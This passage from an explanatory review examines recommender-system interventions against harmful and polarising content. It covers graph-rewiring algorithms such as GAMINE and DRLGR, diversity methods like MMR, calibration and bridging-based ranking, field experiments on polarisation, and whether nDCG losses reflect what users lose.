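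They also ran 50 rewirings on the YouTube graphs with floors of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99. The loosest floor, 0.5, allowed the largest fall. With five links per video, the results for the other three levelled off after about 20 rewirings. The floor made less difference with 20 links per video, presumably because replacing one link changes a smaller share of the list.

These percentages describe the worst video in each graph, and its score stayed very high. A 40% fall from 589 leaves about 350 steps, and an 80% fall from 719 leaves about 150. Few people would watch even 150 recommended videos in a row. If the chance of reaching a neutral video were the same at every step, the 40% fall would raise a viewer's chance of reaching one within ten more videos from 1.7% to 2.8%, and the 80% fall would raise it from 1.4% to 6.5%. Fabbri and colleagues also found that the scores of other harmful videos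 fell, but they showed this only as a plot of the distribution.

Changing a few links can have such an effect on YouTube because so many recommendations lead to the same few videos. Fabbri and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0% if all items receive equally many links and close to 100% if one item receives them all. It was at least 90% for harmful videos on YouTube and at most 50% in the news graphs. They also adapted an earlier algorithm, RePBubLik, to replace links instead of adding them. It lowered the YouTube scores considerably but did little better than random choice on news.

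The relevance scores also came from a model. For YouTube, Fabbri and colleagues counted how often simulated browsing had moved from one video to another, then converted the counts into scores between 0 and 1 with a standard statistical method. For news, they measured how similar the articles' texts were. No viewer saw the changed recommendations, so the tests did not measure whether people would have clicked on or liked them.

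### A walk that keeps coming back

In *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, Coupette, Neumann and Gionis objected that a segregation score leaves out whatever the viewer watches after the first neutral video. Suppose that harmful video A leads only to neutral video C, and C leads only back to A. A has a segregation score of 1, the lowest possible, although half of the videos the viewer watches are harmful. Fabbri and colleagues' algorithm could not lower this score, and it never changes the recommendation list of a neutral video such as C.

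Coupette and colleagues let the walk continue through neutral videos and assumed that the viewer stops after each video with a fixed probability, α (alpha). With α at 0.05, viewers watch 20 videos on average. Harm scores can be graded instead of yes-or-no. The quantity to minimise is then the total exposure:

total exposure = Σ F_ij × harm_j

F_ij is now the expected number of times a viewer who starts at video i watches video j before stopping, and the sum runs over all pairs of videos. Dividing the total by the number of videos gives the average harm per session.

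With α at 0.05, a viewer who starts at A and alternates between A and C watches A about 10.3 times. If C led instead to another neutral video that never led back, the viewer would watch A once. This change would lower total exposure but leave A's segregation score at 1.

The new measure gives every video the same weight as a starting point, regardless of popularity, which Coupette and colleagues call unrealistic for many applications. When α is 0.2, the average session is only five videos long, and their algorithm reduced exposure by a smaller fraction than when α was 0.05.

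### GAMINE

Their algorithm, GAMINE, is also greedy. The benefit of a rewiring depends mainly on how often viewers follow the link and on how much more harm they can expect after the old target than after the new one. GAMINE multiplies these two quantities for each link, calculates the exact benefit for the 100 most promising candidates, makes the best change and repeats. When there is a relevance floor, it takes the 100 most relevant videos, drops any that would violate the floor, and uses the one with the lowest expected harm from that point on as the replacement.

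On a YouTube graph of 40,415 videos with five links each, GAMINE halved total exposure by rewiring 100 of the 202,075 links, or about one in 2,000, with an nDCG floor of 0.95. The average number of harmful videos in a 20-video session fell from 8 or 9 to about 4. The starting figure is a poor guide to YouTube as a whole, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose the channels to study radicalisation, and 53% of the videos in the graph counted as harmful in this test. Before the rewiring, harmful videos made up only about 42% of views, so the recommendations already led viewers towards neutral videos on average.

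Coupette and colleagues also tested simpler rules without a floor. Picking the most-visited video and replacing its most harmful link worked nearly as well as GAMINE. Picking the most harmful target and looking for a popular video that links to it worked badly. A platform with little computing time could therefore start with its most-visited videos.

A hundred rewirings would barely change average nDCG. They alter at most 100 of the 40,415 lists, so a loss of 5% on each would lower the average by about 0.0001. But viewers would see the altered lists more often than their small number suggests, because GAMINE tends to choose heavily visited videos.

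The floor is stricter than it looks because Coupette and colleagues use another version of nDCG. They weight each recommendation by its relevance rank among all the videos on the site and ignore its position in the list. In the five-post example, replacing the top post with the 0.4 post gives 0.657 with their formula, against 0.773 with the standard one. In a list of 5, 10 or 20 links, replacing the most relevant recommendation always lowers nDCG by more than 10%, even if the replacement has an equal relevance score. A floor of 0.9 or higher therefore rules out replacing the top recommendation on any video, however harmful that recommendation is. In their simulations, the top link received at most 35% of clicks. If real viewers choose it more often, or the site plays it automatically, these floors prevent the most important link from being replaced.

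#### The comparison with the earlier algorithm

Coupette and colleagues reimplemented Fabbri and colleagues' algorithm and compared it with GAMINE on the same YouTube graphs. With nDCG floors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, GAMINE did better on every measure, including the highest segregation score, which it isn't designed to reduce. The older algorithm stopped early because it could find no rewiring that lowered that score. With a floor of 0.5, the older algorithm did better on segregation, while GAMINE reduced total exposure more, in some cases by twice as much.

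GAMINE has a different objective from Fabbri and colleagues' algorithm. It can also change the lists of neutral videos and swap one harmful video for another, both of which their rules forbid. Under a strict floor, those extra options may account for much of its advantage.

At a floor of 0.99, GAMINE often replaced a harmful video with one that was equally harmful or worse. With a floor this strict, the permitted replacements are usually very similar to the original, so GAMINE reduces total exposure by choosing one whose own recommendations lead out of the harmful cluster. For example, it might replace a mildly harmful video that leads to ten more with a very harmful one that leads back to neutral content. This reduces exposure for someone who keeps watching, but may increase it for someone who stops after one more video.

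#### What the guarantee covers

Coupette and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, greedy rewiring achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest reduction possible with the same number of rewirings. The graph must contain enough "safe" items, from which no chain of recommendations leads to anything harmful. All their YouTube graphs and about two thirds of their news graphs met this requirement.

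The guarantee doesn't apply with a relevance floor, because the safe items may be too irrelevant to use. The halving of exposure at 0.95 is therefore an experimental result, with no proof that it is close to the best possible. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much exposure remains. If the best rewirings would cut exposure from 100 to 10, a greedy algorithm could satisfy the guarantee and still leave 43.

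*Minimizing Hitting Time between Disparate Groups with Shortcut Edges* (2023) studies a version of the problem that adds links between two groups in a network, instead of replacing existing ones, to reduce the average number of steps from one group to the other. A greedy method can get as close as desired to the best average if it is allowed to add more links than the best solution uses. This result does not apply directly to a "watch next" list of fixed length, which has no room for extra links.

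### Why the news results were weaker

On news articles from January 2021, GAMINE reduced total exposure by about 30% at best after 100 rewirings, again with a floor of 0.95. It had achieved a similar reduction on YouTube after about ten. Coupette and colleagues traced the difference to the structure of the graphs:

- Links to news articles were spread much more evenly, so there were few hubs where one change would affect many sessions.
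- Reliable and unreliable articles linked to each other more often. A reader who left an unreliable article for a reliable one was likely to meet another unreliable one soon.
- Expected harm differed less from one article to the next, which left less to gain by exchanging one target for another.

The relevance floor had almost no effect on news recommendations. For articles about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, floors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 gave identical results, because the top 100 candidates had such close similarity scores that nearly any replacement from that group satisfied the floor. GAMINE was limited instead by the rule that it could choose only from those 100.

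Much of this contrast probably comes from how the researchers built the graphs. The YouTube links came from recorded recommendations, but the news links came from text similarity, and no news site had shown them to readers. A real news site's recommendations might concentrate on a few popular stories, which would make its graph more like YouTube's. The results are therefore better evidence about how concentrated links differ from evenly spread ones than about how video differs from news.

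Fabbri and colleagues reported cuts of 60% or more on news, but these were cuts in the highest segregation score, which can fall when one closed pocket of articles is opened up, even if most harmful reading stays the same. When Coupette and colleagues tested Fabbri's algorithm on three news collections, it could not lower the highest score at all on two of them. Readers in this model stop after 20 articles on average, so no segregation score can exceed 20, and the highest score in both collections was 19.99. Several separate pockets may have tied at that level, so that no single rewiring could reduce the maximum. On the third collection, the algorithm achieved a larger reduction under a stricter minimum for recommendation quality. This is possible only because the algorithm is greedy, and the choice that looks best at first can lead to a worse result later.

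### How much depends on the labels

Fabbri and colleagues counted three groups of videos as harmful, which together make up 16,286 of the 40,415 videos in the graph. Only 4% of these come from alt-right channels, the most extreme group, while 55% are alt-lite and 41% belong to the intellectual dark web. Many of these videos would fall outside the definition of extremist content given earlier.

Coupette and colleagues repeated their tests with four sets of harm scores, two with yes-or-no labels and two with graded scores. The broader sets add channels for "incels" (men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships), Men Going Their Own Way (who avoid relationships with women), men's rights activists and pick-up artists.

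| Channel category | Videos | Narrow labels | Broad labels | First graded scores | Second graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-right | 658 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alt-lite | 8,908 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Intellectual dark web | 6,720 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Incels, Men Going Their Own Way | 475 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Men's rights, pick-up artists | 4,581 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All others | 19,073 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
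| Average harm per session before rewiring | | 6.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |

GAMINE reduced exposure by the largest percentage with the narrow labels and by the smallest with the second set of graded scores, which rate the intellectual dark web as less harmful than the anti-feminist channels. The reductions with the broad labels and the first set of graded scores were similar and fell between these two. The halving of exposure at a floor of 0.95 was obtained with the broad labels.

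Fabbri and colleagues' algorithm was far more sensitive to the labels. It worked on the YouTube graphs with the narrow labels but could not reduce the highest segregation score with the broad ones, even though the videos and links were the same and only one video in eight had a different label. A designer using this algorithm might conclude that rewiring was either very effective or useless, depending on whether pick-up artists counted as harmful.

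Coupette and colleagues also swapped or reversed some harm scores at random to imitate labelling errors. Moderate errors hardly changed the expected harm for the typical video. The largest changes were for videos that the errors made look safer than they were, because GAMINE might not rewire links to them. Random errors are a mild test, however, since a classifier that consistently missed one movement's videos would leave the algorithm unable to detect a whole cluster.

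### DRLGR: learning which links to change

Researchers have since used rewiring for other purposes. *Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness* (2026), for example, uses it to make a network ranking fairer between groups. For radicalisation, *Mitigating radicalization in recommender systems by rewiring graph with deep reinforcement learning* (Berjawi, Fenza and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed greedy rule with DRLGR (Deep Reinforcement Learning Graph Rewiring), a program that learns by trial and error. Berjawi's doctoral thesis, *Cybersecurity and Cyber Intelligence Measures for Monitoring, Preventing, and Mitigating Radicalization Pathways* (2026), describes the method in detail.

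DRLGR uses a different measure of harm. A simulated viewer starts at a radical video and continues until they have reached three neutral ones. For each video on the path, the program calculates what share of its recommendations are radical. It averages these shares to get the viewer's score, then averages the scores of all simulated viewers to get an overall radicalisation score between 0 and 1. When a viewer's score passes a threshold, the program may redirect a link between two radical videos to a neutral one. Its reward is the resulting fall in the overall score, and over many attempts it learns which links bring the largest rewards.

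The lowest threshold that Berjawi tried, 0.5, worked best. With 5 or 10 links per video, 50 rewirings reduced the radicalisation score on YouTube by about 70%. A path that avoids every changed list keeps its old score, so most of the simulated viewers must have passed through the same few dozen lists. This again suggests that much of the traffic goes through a few hubs.

Berjawi compared DRLGR with Fabbri and colleagues' algorithm. The older algorithm reduced the score faster over the first 25 to 30 rewirings and then levelled off, while DRLGR kept improving and usually overtook it. On the most densely linked graphs, DRLGR's reduction was about 20% greater after 100 rewirings. On two graphs, the older algorithm stayed ahead throughout.

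This is weak evidence that the learned method is better. The comparison used DRLGR's own radicalisation score, which the older algorithm was not designed to reduce. Berjawi reports statistically significant differences on four of the six YouTube graphs after 50 rewirings, but reports no test against the older algorithm after 100, where DRLGR's lead was largest. The comparison also left out GAMINE, which was by then the more obvious method to compare against.

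Berjawi also does not describe a relevance floor. Without one, the program can choose neutral videos that are barely related to what the viewer was watching, so its 70% figure is not comparable with the reductions that Fabbri and colleagues or Coupette and colleagues achieved under a floor. Berjawi reports that engagement remained stable, but the viewers were synthetic agents, and Berjawi cautions that real people may respond differently.

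## Does a more diverse feed cost relevance, and does it reduce polarisation?

Unlike demotion, replacement and rewiring, a diversity intervention doesn't need harm labels, only a way to tell which items resemble each other or which side each one comes from. The hope is that seeing more of the other side's views will make people less hostile to it. The studies below measure any loss of relevance by nDCG in offline tests, other offline measures of accuracy, or clicks in a small field trial.

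### Maximal marginal relevance

Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced maximal marginal relevance (MMR) in 1998 to reorder search results that repeat each other. The system builds the list one item at a time, and at each step adds the item with the highest value of:

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already in the list

Here λ is the weight on relevance, so a lower λ gives more variety.

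In another version of the five-post example, the posts with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 come from one political camp and those with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 come from the other. Two posts have a similarity of 1 if they share a camp and 0 if they don't, and λ is 0.7. The 0.9 post goes first. For second place, the 0.8 post gets 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.26, while the 0.6 post gets 0.42 because it is from the other camp, so it goes second. The final order is 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, with an nDCG of 0.985.

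After the second post, both camps are in the list, so every remaining post has the same penalty and the rest follow in order of relevance. With such crude labels, MMR brings forward only one post from the other camp, however long the list is. With a finer measure, such as the similarity of the posts' texts, the penalty continues to affect the order further down.

MMR also diversifies a feed only by the features its similarity measure captures. *D-RDW* (2025) compared several methods on EB-NeRD, a Danish news dataset, and MMR's lists were among those that differed most in emotional tone from the pool of available articles.

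### Calibrated recommendation

Calibration aims for particular proportions. Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, worried that a system that maximises accuracy would show only romances to someone who watches romances 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. In a calibrated list, as da Silva and Jannach (2025) explain in *Calibrated Recommendations*, the mix of items matches the mix in the user's past choices. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

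KL = Σ p(g) × log(p(g) / q(g))

Here p(g) is the target share of category g and q(g) is its share of the list. For Steck's viewer and a list of ten films, KL (with natural logarithms) is 0.154 with nine romances, 0.028 with eight and 0 with seven. The system looks for the list that maximises (1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × KL. *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes that other measures of mismatch would work.

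For polarisation, the target mix of content matters far more than the formula. If 90% of what someone reads is conservative, a list calibrated to their history will be 90% conservative too. This calibration protects a user's minority interests, but it doesn't add views the user never reads.

Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, used a system that chose ten Associated Press stories for a daily newsletter. It aimed to match topics to each reader's own history, but to match the balance of domestic and world news to the mix the agency had published that day. A designer could treat political viewpoints the same way as that balance, but would have to decide whether the target should be an even split, the mix among available articles or something else.

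### Limits on the share of one viewpoint

A system that learns from clicks tends to settle on whatever kind of content a user clicks most. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Polarization in Personalization*, let the system keep learning but restrict the mix it can choose from. An earlier version of the work, *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (2018), gives the rule for each group of content i:

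lower limit_i ≤ Σ p_a ≤ upper limit_i

Here p_a is the probability that the system shows item a next, and the sum covers all items in the group. If Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning articles each have an upper limit of 75%, at least 25% of what a Republican sees, on average, will lean Democratic. The system can still pick the Democratic-leaning articles that this reader is most likely to want.

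Because the limits apply to probabilities, a particular feed can still be one-sided. If the system draws each of ten articles independently, with a 25% chance of choosing one from the other side, about 6% of feeds will contain no such articles.

### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking is based on who approves of the content, while the first three methods use the content itself or its source. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes several possible signals, including survey answers and the tone of the language, but the best known is "diverse approval", meaning approval from people who usually disagree.

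*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, used two such rules. Max-min agreement ranks each item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. The other rule comes from Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users attach context to misleading posts and publishes a note only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. In simplified form, its model of how user u will rate note n is:

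rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The term μ is the overall average, and i_u allows for users who rate everything generously. The product f_u × f_n is large when the user and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the part of the note's rating that doesn't depend on sides, and the system ranks notes by it.

The two rules can disagree. In the table below, 80% of the people who rate the posts are on the left. For the last column, I assume that every rater is equally generous and that the two sides are mirror images, so the side-independent part is halfway between the two groups' approval rates.

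| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Overall approval | Max-min score | Side-independent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 95% | 15% | 79% | 15% | 55% |
| Left-leaning | 95% | 35% | 83% | 35% | 65% |
| Shared | 60% | 55% | 59% | 55% | 57.5% |

The shared post ranks last by overall approval and first by max-min agreement. It ranks second by the side-independent part, because that part corrects for the left's greater numbers but still rewards enthusiasm on one side. The real Community Notes algorithm makes further adjustments and infers each rater's side from their ratings.

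Bridging can also reduce relevance more for one side than the other. Suppose a feed contains only the left-leaning post and the shared one, and each user's relevance scores equal their side's approval rates. Putting the shared post first gives users on the left an nDCG of 0.903, while users on the right still have an nDCG of 1 because they prefer the shared post.

Neither rule depends on what people are agreeing about, so a photograph of a puppy would do very well under both. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open how a system can distinguish a political divide from a harmless one, such as that between librarians and people who like fishing. They also leave open whether platforms have enough posts with diverse approval to make a difference, and how far bridging conflicts with engagement.

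### The measured cost of variety

Several groups have measured what the other kinds of variety cost. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) reports nDCG at different strengths of personalisation. A setting of 1.0 relies most heavily on the reader's past preferences and −1.0 relies on them least. On a news dataset called NPR, nDCG for the first five articles was:

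| Personalisation setting | nDCG | Loss relative to the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.451 | 23% |
| −0.4 | 0.559 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.587 | |
| 1.0 | 0.561 | 4% |

nDCG was highest at a mild setting, and strong personalisation lowered it about as much as a moderate move in the other direction. On EB-NeRD, nDCG also peaked at mild to moderate settings. A designer who starts from a heavily personalised feed may therefore gain some nDCG by adding a little variety, but adding more can reduce nDCG substantially, as the 23% loss shows.

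In *Random Walks with Erasure*, Paudel and Bernstein (2021) collected tweets about the 2016 Brexit referendum, the 2016 US presidential election and the 2017 German election. They estimated the political position of each user, prominent account and shared link from who had shared what. Judging individual links rather than outlets matters because people may share a story from an outlet whose politics they oppose. Remain supporters, for example, widely shared a *Daily Telegraph* story about a broken Leave promise, even though the newspaper backed Leave.

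Their recommender simulates walks through the network, from a user to something they shared, then to another user who shared it, then to something else that person shared. Items where many walks end rank highest. The new method sends some walks back to the start, with probabilities that depend on the political positions of the user and the item. This is meant to favour "bridge" items, which are just across the political centre from the user.

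The political range of the top ten recommendations grew by 4% to 20% across the six datasets, compared with the same walk without cancellations. Accuracy hardly changed. AUC, the chance that the system ranks an item the user shared above one they didn't, was the same to two decimal places in all six. In the smallest dataset, of German links, the hit rate fell from 0.36 to 0.34.

I wouldn't conclude from this that a feed can gain political variety without losing relevance. Paudel and Bernstein chose the settings that gave the best AUC, so the test shows how much variety could be added with almost no loss of AUC. That increase was usually under 10%. The test doesn't show how much AUC would fall if the range doubled. Range can also overstate variety because it depends only on the two most extreme items in the list, so one distant post among nine similar ones can raise it.

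Celis and colleagues tested strong limits, but they measured simulated reward rather than nDCG. In an artificial example, users clicked on the best item from their preferred side with probability 0.82 and on the best item from the other side with probability 0.72. Because these probabilities differ by 0.1, guaranteeing each side a minimum share reduced the reward by about a tenth of that share. A 25% minimum therefore reduced it by about 0.025, or 3%. A larger gap between the two sides would increase the loss.

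For a more realistic test, Celis and colleagues used records of 21 people reading 3,403 news articles in seven categories, such as sports and politics. They limited how far any category's share could differ between two users. Capping the difference at 75 percentage points reduced the reward by about 5%, and capping it near 50 points reduced it by about 10%. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, because they assumed that readers got nothing from categories they had never viewed.

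Many offline tests have a similar, unintended bias. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) points out that news datasets record reactions only to articles that some earlier system chose to show. If a more varied list includes an article the reader never saw, there is no click to count, even if the reader would have liked it. The paper found that accuracy fell moderately as variety increased, and part of that drop may come from the missing data.

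A field trial avoids this problem. Sun and colleagues sent their newsletters to 120 US readers for five weeks in 2025. One group of 40 received newsletters calibrated by topic alone, and another 40 received newsletters calibrated by both topic and the mix of domestic and world news. The remaining 40 received the second version, with some headlines rewritten by a language model to connect the story to the reader's interests. The final settings gave relevance a weight of 0.15, the topic mix 0.25 and the domestic-world mix 0.60.

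The gap between the mix of domestic and world news in readers' clicks and the agency's own mix shrank by about 93%, with no significant loss of clicks. But only 67 of the 120 readers clicked on anything, or roughly 22 per group, and a trial that small could easily miss a real loss. The trial also balanced stories by geography, and an American who is happy to read about an election in Japan may be less willing to read an opponent's case on abortion.

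### Is the trade-off partly an artefact of the measure?

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, explain why variety lowers measured accuracy even though users often seem to like it. They argue that standard measures add up the value of every item in the list, while people typically use only the best one or two.

Suppose a list has two places, and the user wants topic A with probability 0.6 and topic B with probability 0.4. Assume that any item on the topic the user wants will satisfy them.

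| List | Expected number of hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| Two A items | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| One A and one B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Two A items score higher than a mixed list on a measure that adds up hits. But if the user needs only one good item, the mixed list is much better, because it always contains one. With relevance scores of 0.6 for each A item and 0.4 for each B item, the mixed list has an nDCG of 0.871. Switching to the mixed list therefore lowers nDCG by 13%, even though it raises the chance of success from 60% to 100%. This happens because DCG scores each item separately.

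The model behind this example assumes that each user wants exactly one type of item and that the system knows only the probability of each type being wanted. Items of the right type have random values, and all others are worth nothing. The system picks n items, and the user benefits from the best k of them. When k equals n, the best list contains the n items with the highest expected values, which may all be of one type. When k is small, a twentieth romance adds little to the nineteen already there, so an item of another type is a better use of the place.

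How much variety is best depends on how the items' values are distributed. For the user above and a long list, the model gives these shares:

| Values of items on the right topic | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Each satisfies with the same fixed probability | 50% | 50% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and a maximum | 55% | 45% |
| Exponential (high values are increasingly rare) | 60% | 40% |
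| Heavy-tailed (Pareto with exponent 2) | 69% | 31% |

The third row reproduces Steck's calibration, in which each topic's share of the list equals the probability that the user wants it. In the last row, a few items are far more valuable than the rest, so it is better to keep searching within the more likely topic. With even heavier tails, the best list approaches one made up entirely of A.

The two-place example assumes that an item on the right topic always satisfies the user. If it does so only with probability q, two A items give a 1.2q − 0.6q² chance of at least one hit, and the mixed list gives q. When q is below one third, two A items are better even by this measure, because a second item on the likelier topic adds more to the chance of a hit than a first item on the other. Longer lists favour a mix even when q is low. With q at 0.2, the best list of ten has six A items and four B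 items. Most of Peng and colleagues' results are about very long lists, and the theorem that gives equal shares doesn't rule out a one-sided list of two.

People also use a feed differently from a film menu. Someone choosing a film for the evening needs only one, but someone scrolling through short videos may watch most of what appears. As the number of items used (k) approaches the number shown (n), the model's reason for variety disappears. That reason can still hold under moderate use, at least when values are spread evenly. For the user above, Peng and colleagues' formula guarantees roughly the 55:45 split in a list of 20 if the user takes up to five items, and in a list of 100 if they take up to 41. Peng and colleagues also stress that there are reasons for variety outside the model, including that people may get bored.

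A more basic problem for polarisation is that the model recommends topic B because the user might want it. If a committed partisan has no interest in the other side's arguments, the probability that they want them is zero and the best list contains none. Peng and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason to doubt the reported loss of relevance from serving a user's secondary interests, but a much weaker reason to doubt the loss from showing people views they reject.

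### Variety is not harm reduction

A varied list can still contain extremist items, and MMR can promote them. Suppose a feed ranks four ordinary posts on one subject, with scores from 0.9 to 0.6, above an extremist post that scores 0.5 and resembles none of them. With λ at 0.7, MMR moves the extremist post to second place because it is so different from the first post. Its exposure rises from 0.387 to 0.631.

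Calibration reproduces whatever share of extremist content the user already watches. Limits on each viewpoint reduce such content only if the designer treats it as a separate group with a low upper limit, which again requires labels. Bridging comes closest to reducing harm, since most people on the other side will disapprove of a partisan extremist. But if both large camps dislike the same small minority, a hateful post about that minority could score well with both.

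*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) tested an intervention that quadrupled the share of news in what people watched and made that news more politically balanced, but had no detectable effect on how much they watched from alt-right, QAnon and similar channels.

### Experiments on attitudes

Experiments on whether varied exposure changes attitudes have used different designs. Christopher Bail and colleagues, in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), paid Twitter users to follow an automated account that retweeted opposing political views. Ro'ee Levy, in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), invited Facebook users to follow news outlets from one side or the other. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent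 but not polarizing* (2023), worked with Facebook's parent company, Meta, to change what the feed showed. In a 2025 study, another team built a video site that looked like YouTube and altered its recommendations. Yu and colleagues changed recommendations on the real YouTube from outside the platform.

| Experiment | Change | US participants | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 24 retweets a day from the other side's politicians, commentators and media | 1,652 Twitter users | One month | Republicans became more conservative; Democrats' slight move to the left was not significant |
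| Levy | An offer to follow up to four liberal or conservative outlets | 37,494 Facebook users | About two months | Slightly less affective polarisation with other-side outlets; no detectable change in opinions |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About a third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 Facebook users | Three months | None detected on eight measures, including affective polarisation |
| YouTube-like site | Balanced or slanted recommendations on policy issues | Nearly 9,000 | One viewing session | Limited effects on policy views |
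| Yu and colleagues | Balanced news videos added to the viewing history | 1,188 YouTube users | Two weeks | None detected, including on affective polarisation |

People arguing against diverse exposure most often cite Bail's result. The shift among Republicans was about 0.1 standard deviations for everyone who received the offer and about 0.6 for those who paid full attention to the account. The second estimate is less certain because it covers only a subgroup.

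Levy's slant effect was much smaller. Offering people outlets from the other side reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations compared with offering them outlets from their own side. *Social Media and Polarization Slides* (2024), a summary of the experiment, adds that people engaged with the new outlets, but that Facebook's algorithm limited how many posts from the other side they saw.

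Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded sources from about 54% of what people saw to 36%. Sources from the other side rose only from about 21% to 28%, so more than half of the freed space went to sources on neither side. The experiment therefore mainly tested a less one-sided feed, and only to a small extent exposure to opponents.

On a real platform, the effect of recommendations is hard to separate from viewers' preferences, because viewers choose from what the algorithm offers and the algorithm responds to their choices. On the YouTube-like site, the researchers set more than 130,000 recommendations themselves to isolate the effect of the supply of videos. People watched videos on gun control or the minimum wage with recommendations that were either balanced or tilted to one side. The tilt affected what they watched but had little effect on their views. A single session provides little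 evidence about the effects of months of viewing, or about the few people who watch extreme material heavily.

Participants in Yu and colleagues' study installed a browser extension that recorded what YouTube recommended and what they watched over four weeks. For one group, the extension also played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes during the second and third weeks. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel. YouTube's algorithm treated these videos as part of the person's history and began to recommend more news.

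| Share of news in the hidden-tab group | Week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 | Week 4, after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

News viewing in the control group stayed at around 4%. A third group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, which made no detectable difference to what they watched. The hidden videos also shifted the politics of people's recommendations towards the centre, most clearly for conservatives. People in the hidden-tab group did not spend measurably less time on YouTube, and they used it on 0.57 more days than the control group during the two treatment weeks. Even so, a survey at the end of the third week found no change in affective polarisation, political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or support for democratic norms.

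### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the experiments measured different things. Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy. Levy measured both opinions and feelings about the other party, and only the feelings changed. People can dislike their opponents a little less without changing their views on policy. We can't determine from Bail's experiment whether its Republicans also became more hostile to Democrats.

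The two results are compatible because Nyhan and colleagues could only rule out effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or more, and an effect the size of Levy's, 0.03, would have been too small for them to detect. Levy also compared outlets from the other side with outlets from the user's own side, which is a bigger contrast than between an altered feed and an ordinary one.

The Republicans in Bail's experiment moved in the opposite direction from what advocates of diversity would hope, and a likely reason is the material they saw. A daily stream of posts by the other side's politicians and commentators is mostly advocacy, and it often attacks the reader's own side. Levy's participants instead got news stories from outlets they chose from those on offer. Ovadya and Thorburn similarly warn, based on this line of research, that indiscriminate exposure to opponents' posts may make relations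 worse. Paudel and Bernstein cite evidence that people with strong views are the most likely to harden them, which is why their recommender looks for items just across the centre. The explanation is still a guess, though I think a good one, because no one has compared these designs on the same people.

The small dose probably explains much of the rest. Yu and colleagues' intervention added about one news video per active day for two weeks. People also get political information from television, friends and family, and most adults have held their party loyalties for years. One extra video a day would be unlikely to change how they felt about the other party.

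Each of these experiments also changed only what some individuals saw, while everyone else, including the people who write the posts, carried on as before. Ovadya and Thorburn's main hope for bridging is that politicians and commentators would write fewer divisive posts if those posts stopped winning attention. An experiment on a few thousand readers can't detect such a change. None of the five tested bridging, although the Prosocial Ranking Challenge has since tried both bridging and added news on real feeds.

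## Does a loss of nDCG show what users lose?

Most of the losses reported so far are drops in nDCG that researchers calculated offline. Such a drop shows what users lose only if it predicts how they would respond to the changed feed and if those responses reflect what they want. Researchers have checked the first condition against engagement in live experiments, and the second by comparing engagement with what users say in surveys.

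### When DCG predicts engagement

Jeunen and colleagues asked when a researcher could use records of an old ranking to predict how users would respond to a new one in an online experiment. Their method adjusts each recorded response for how visible the post would be in its new position:

estimated engagement = average over sessions of Σ response_i × (chance of a view in the new position / chance of a view in the old position)

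Suppose 40% of users viewed a post in fifth place and 4% of all users liked it. One viewer in ten liked it, so if the new ranking puts the post first, where everyone views it, an estimated 10% of users will like it. Adding up these estimates over all posts gives a form of DCG that uses measured viewing rates instead of the logarithm. Jeunen and colleagues proved that this total is right on average under five assumptions. Interventions meant to reduce harm or increase variety can break all five.

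Sessions must be independent, meaning that a user's response to a post doesn't depend on what the feed showed on other visits. Many harm interventions are meant to violate this assumption by leaving people less hostile next week than they would have been. They may also drive some people away. In the large feed experiment behind *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users shared fewer toxic posts largely because they viewed fewer posts of any kind, according to the paper's model. DCG treats the number of visits as fixed, so it doesn't measure such changes.

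For DCG to show what users lose, the chance that a user views a post must depend only on its position. A vicious argument near the top of a feed might make one reader close the app and keep another in the comments for ten minutes, so fewer people reach the posts below. Removing the argument would change how many people view those posts, but DCG would still use the old viewing rates.

A loss of nDCG shows what users lose only if their response to a post doesn't depend on the other posts in the list. As explained earlier, this assumption leaves out any value readers get from variety. Harm interventions can also break it if a polite post gets a better reception when it no longer follows an insult.

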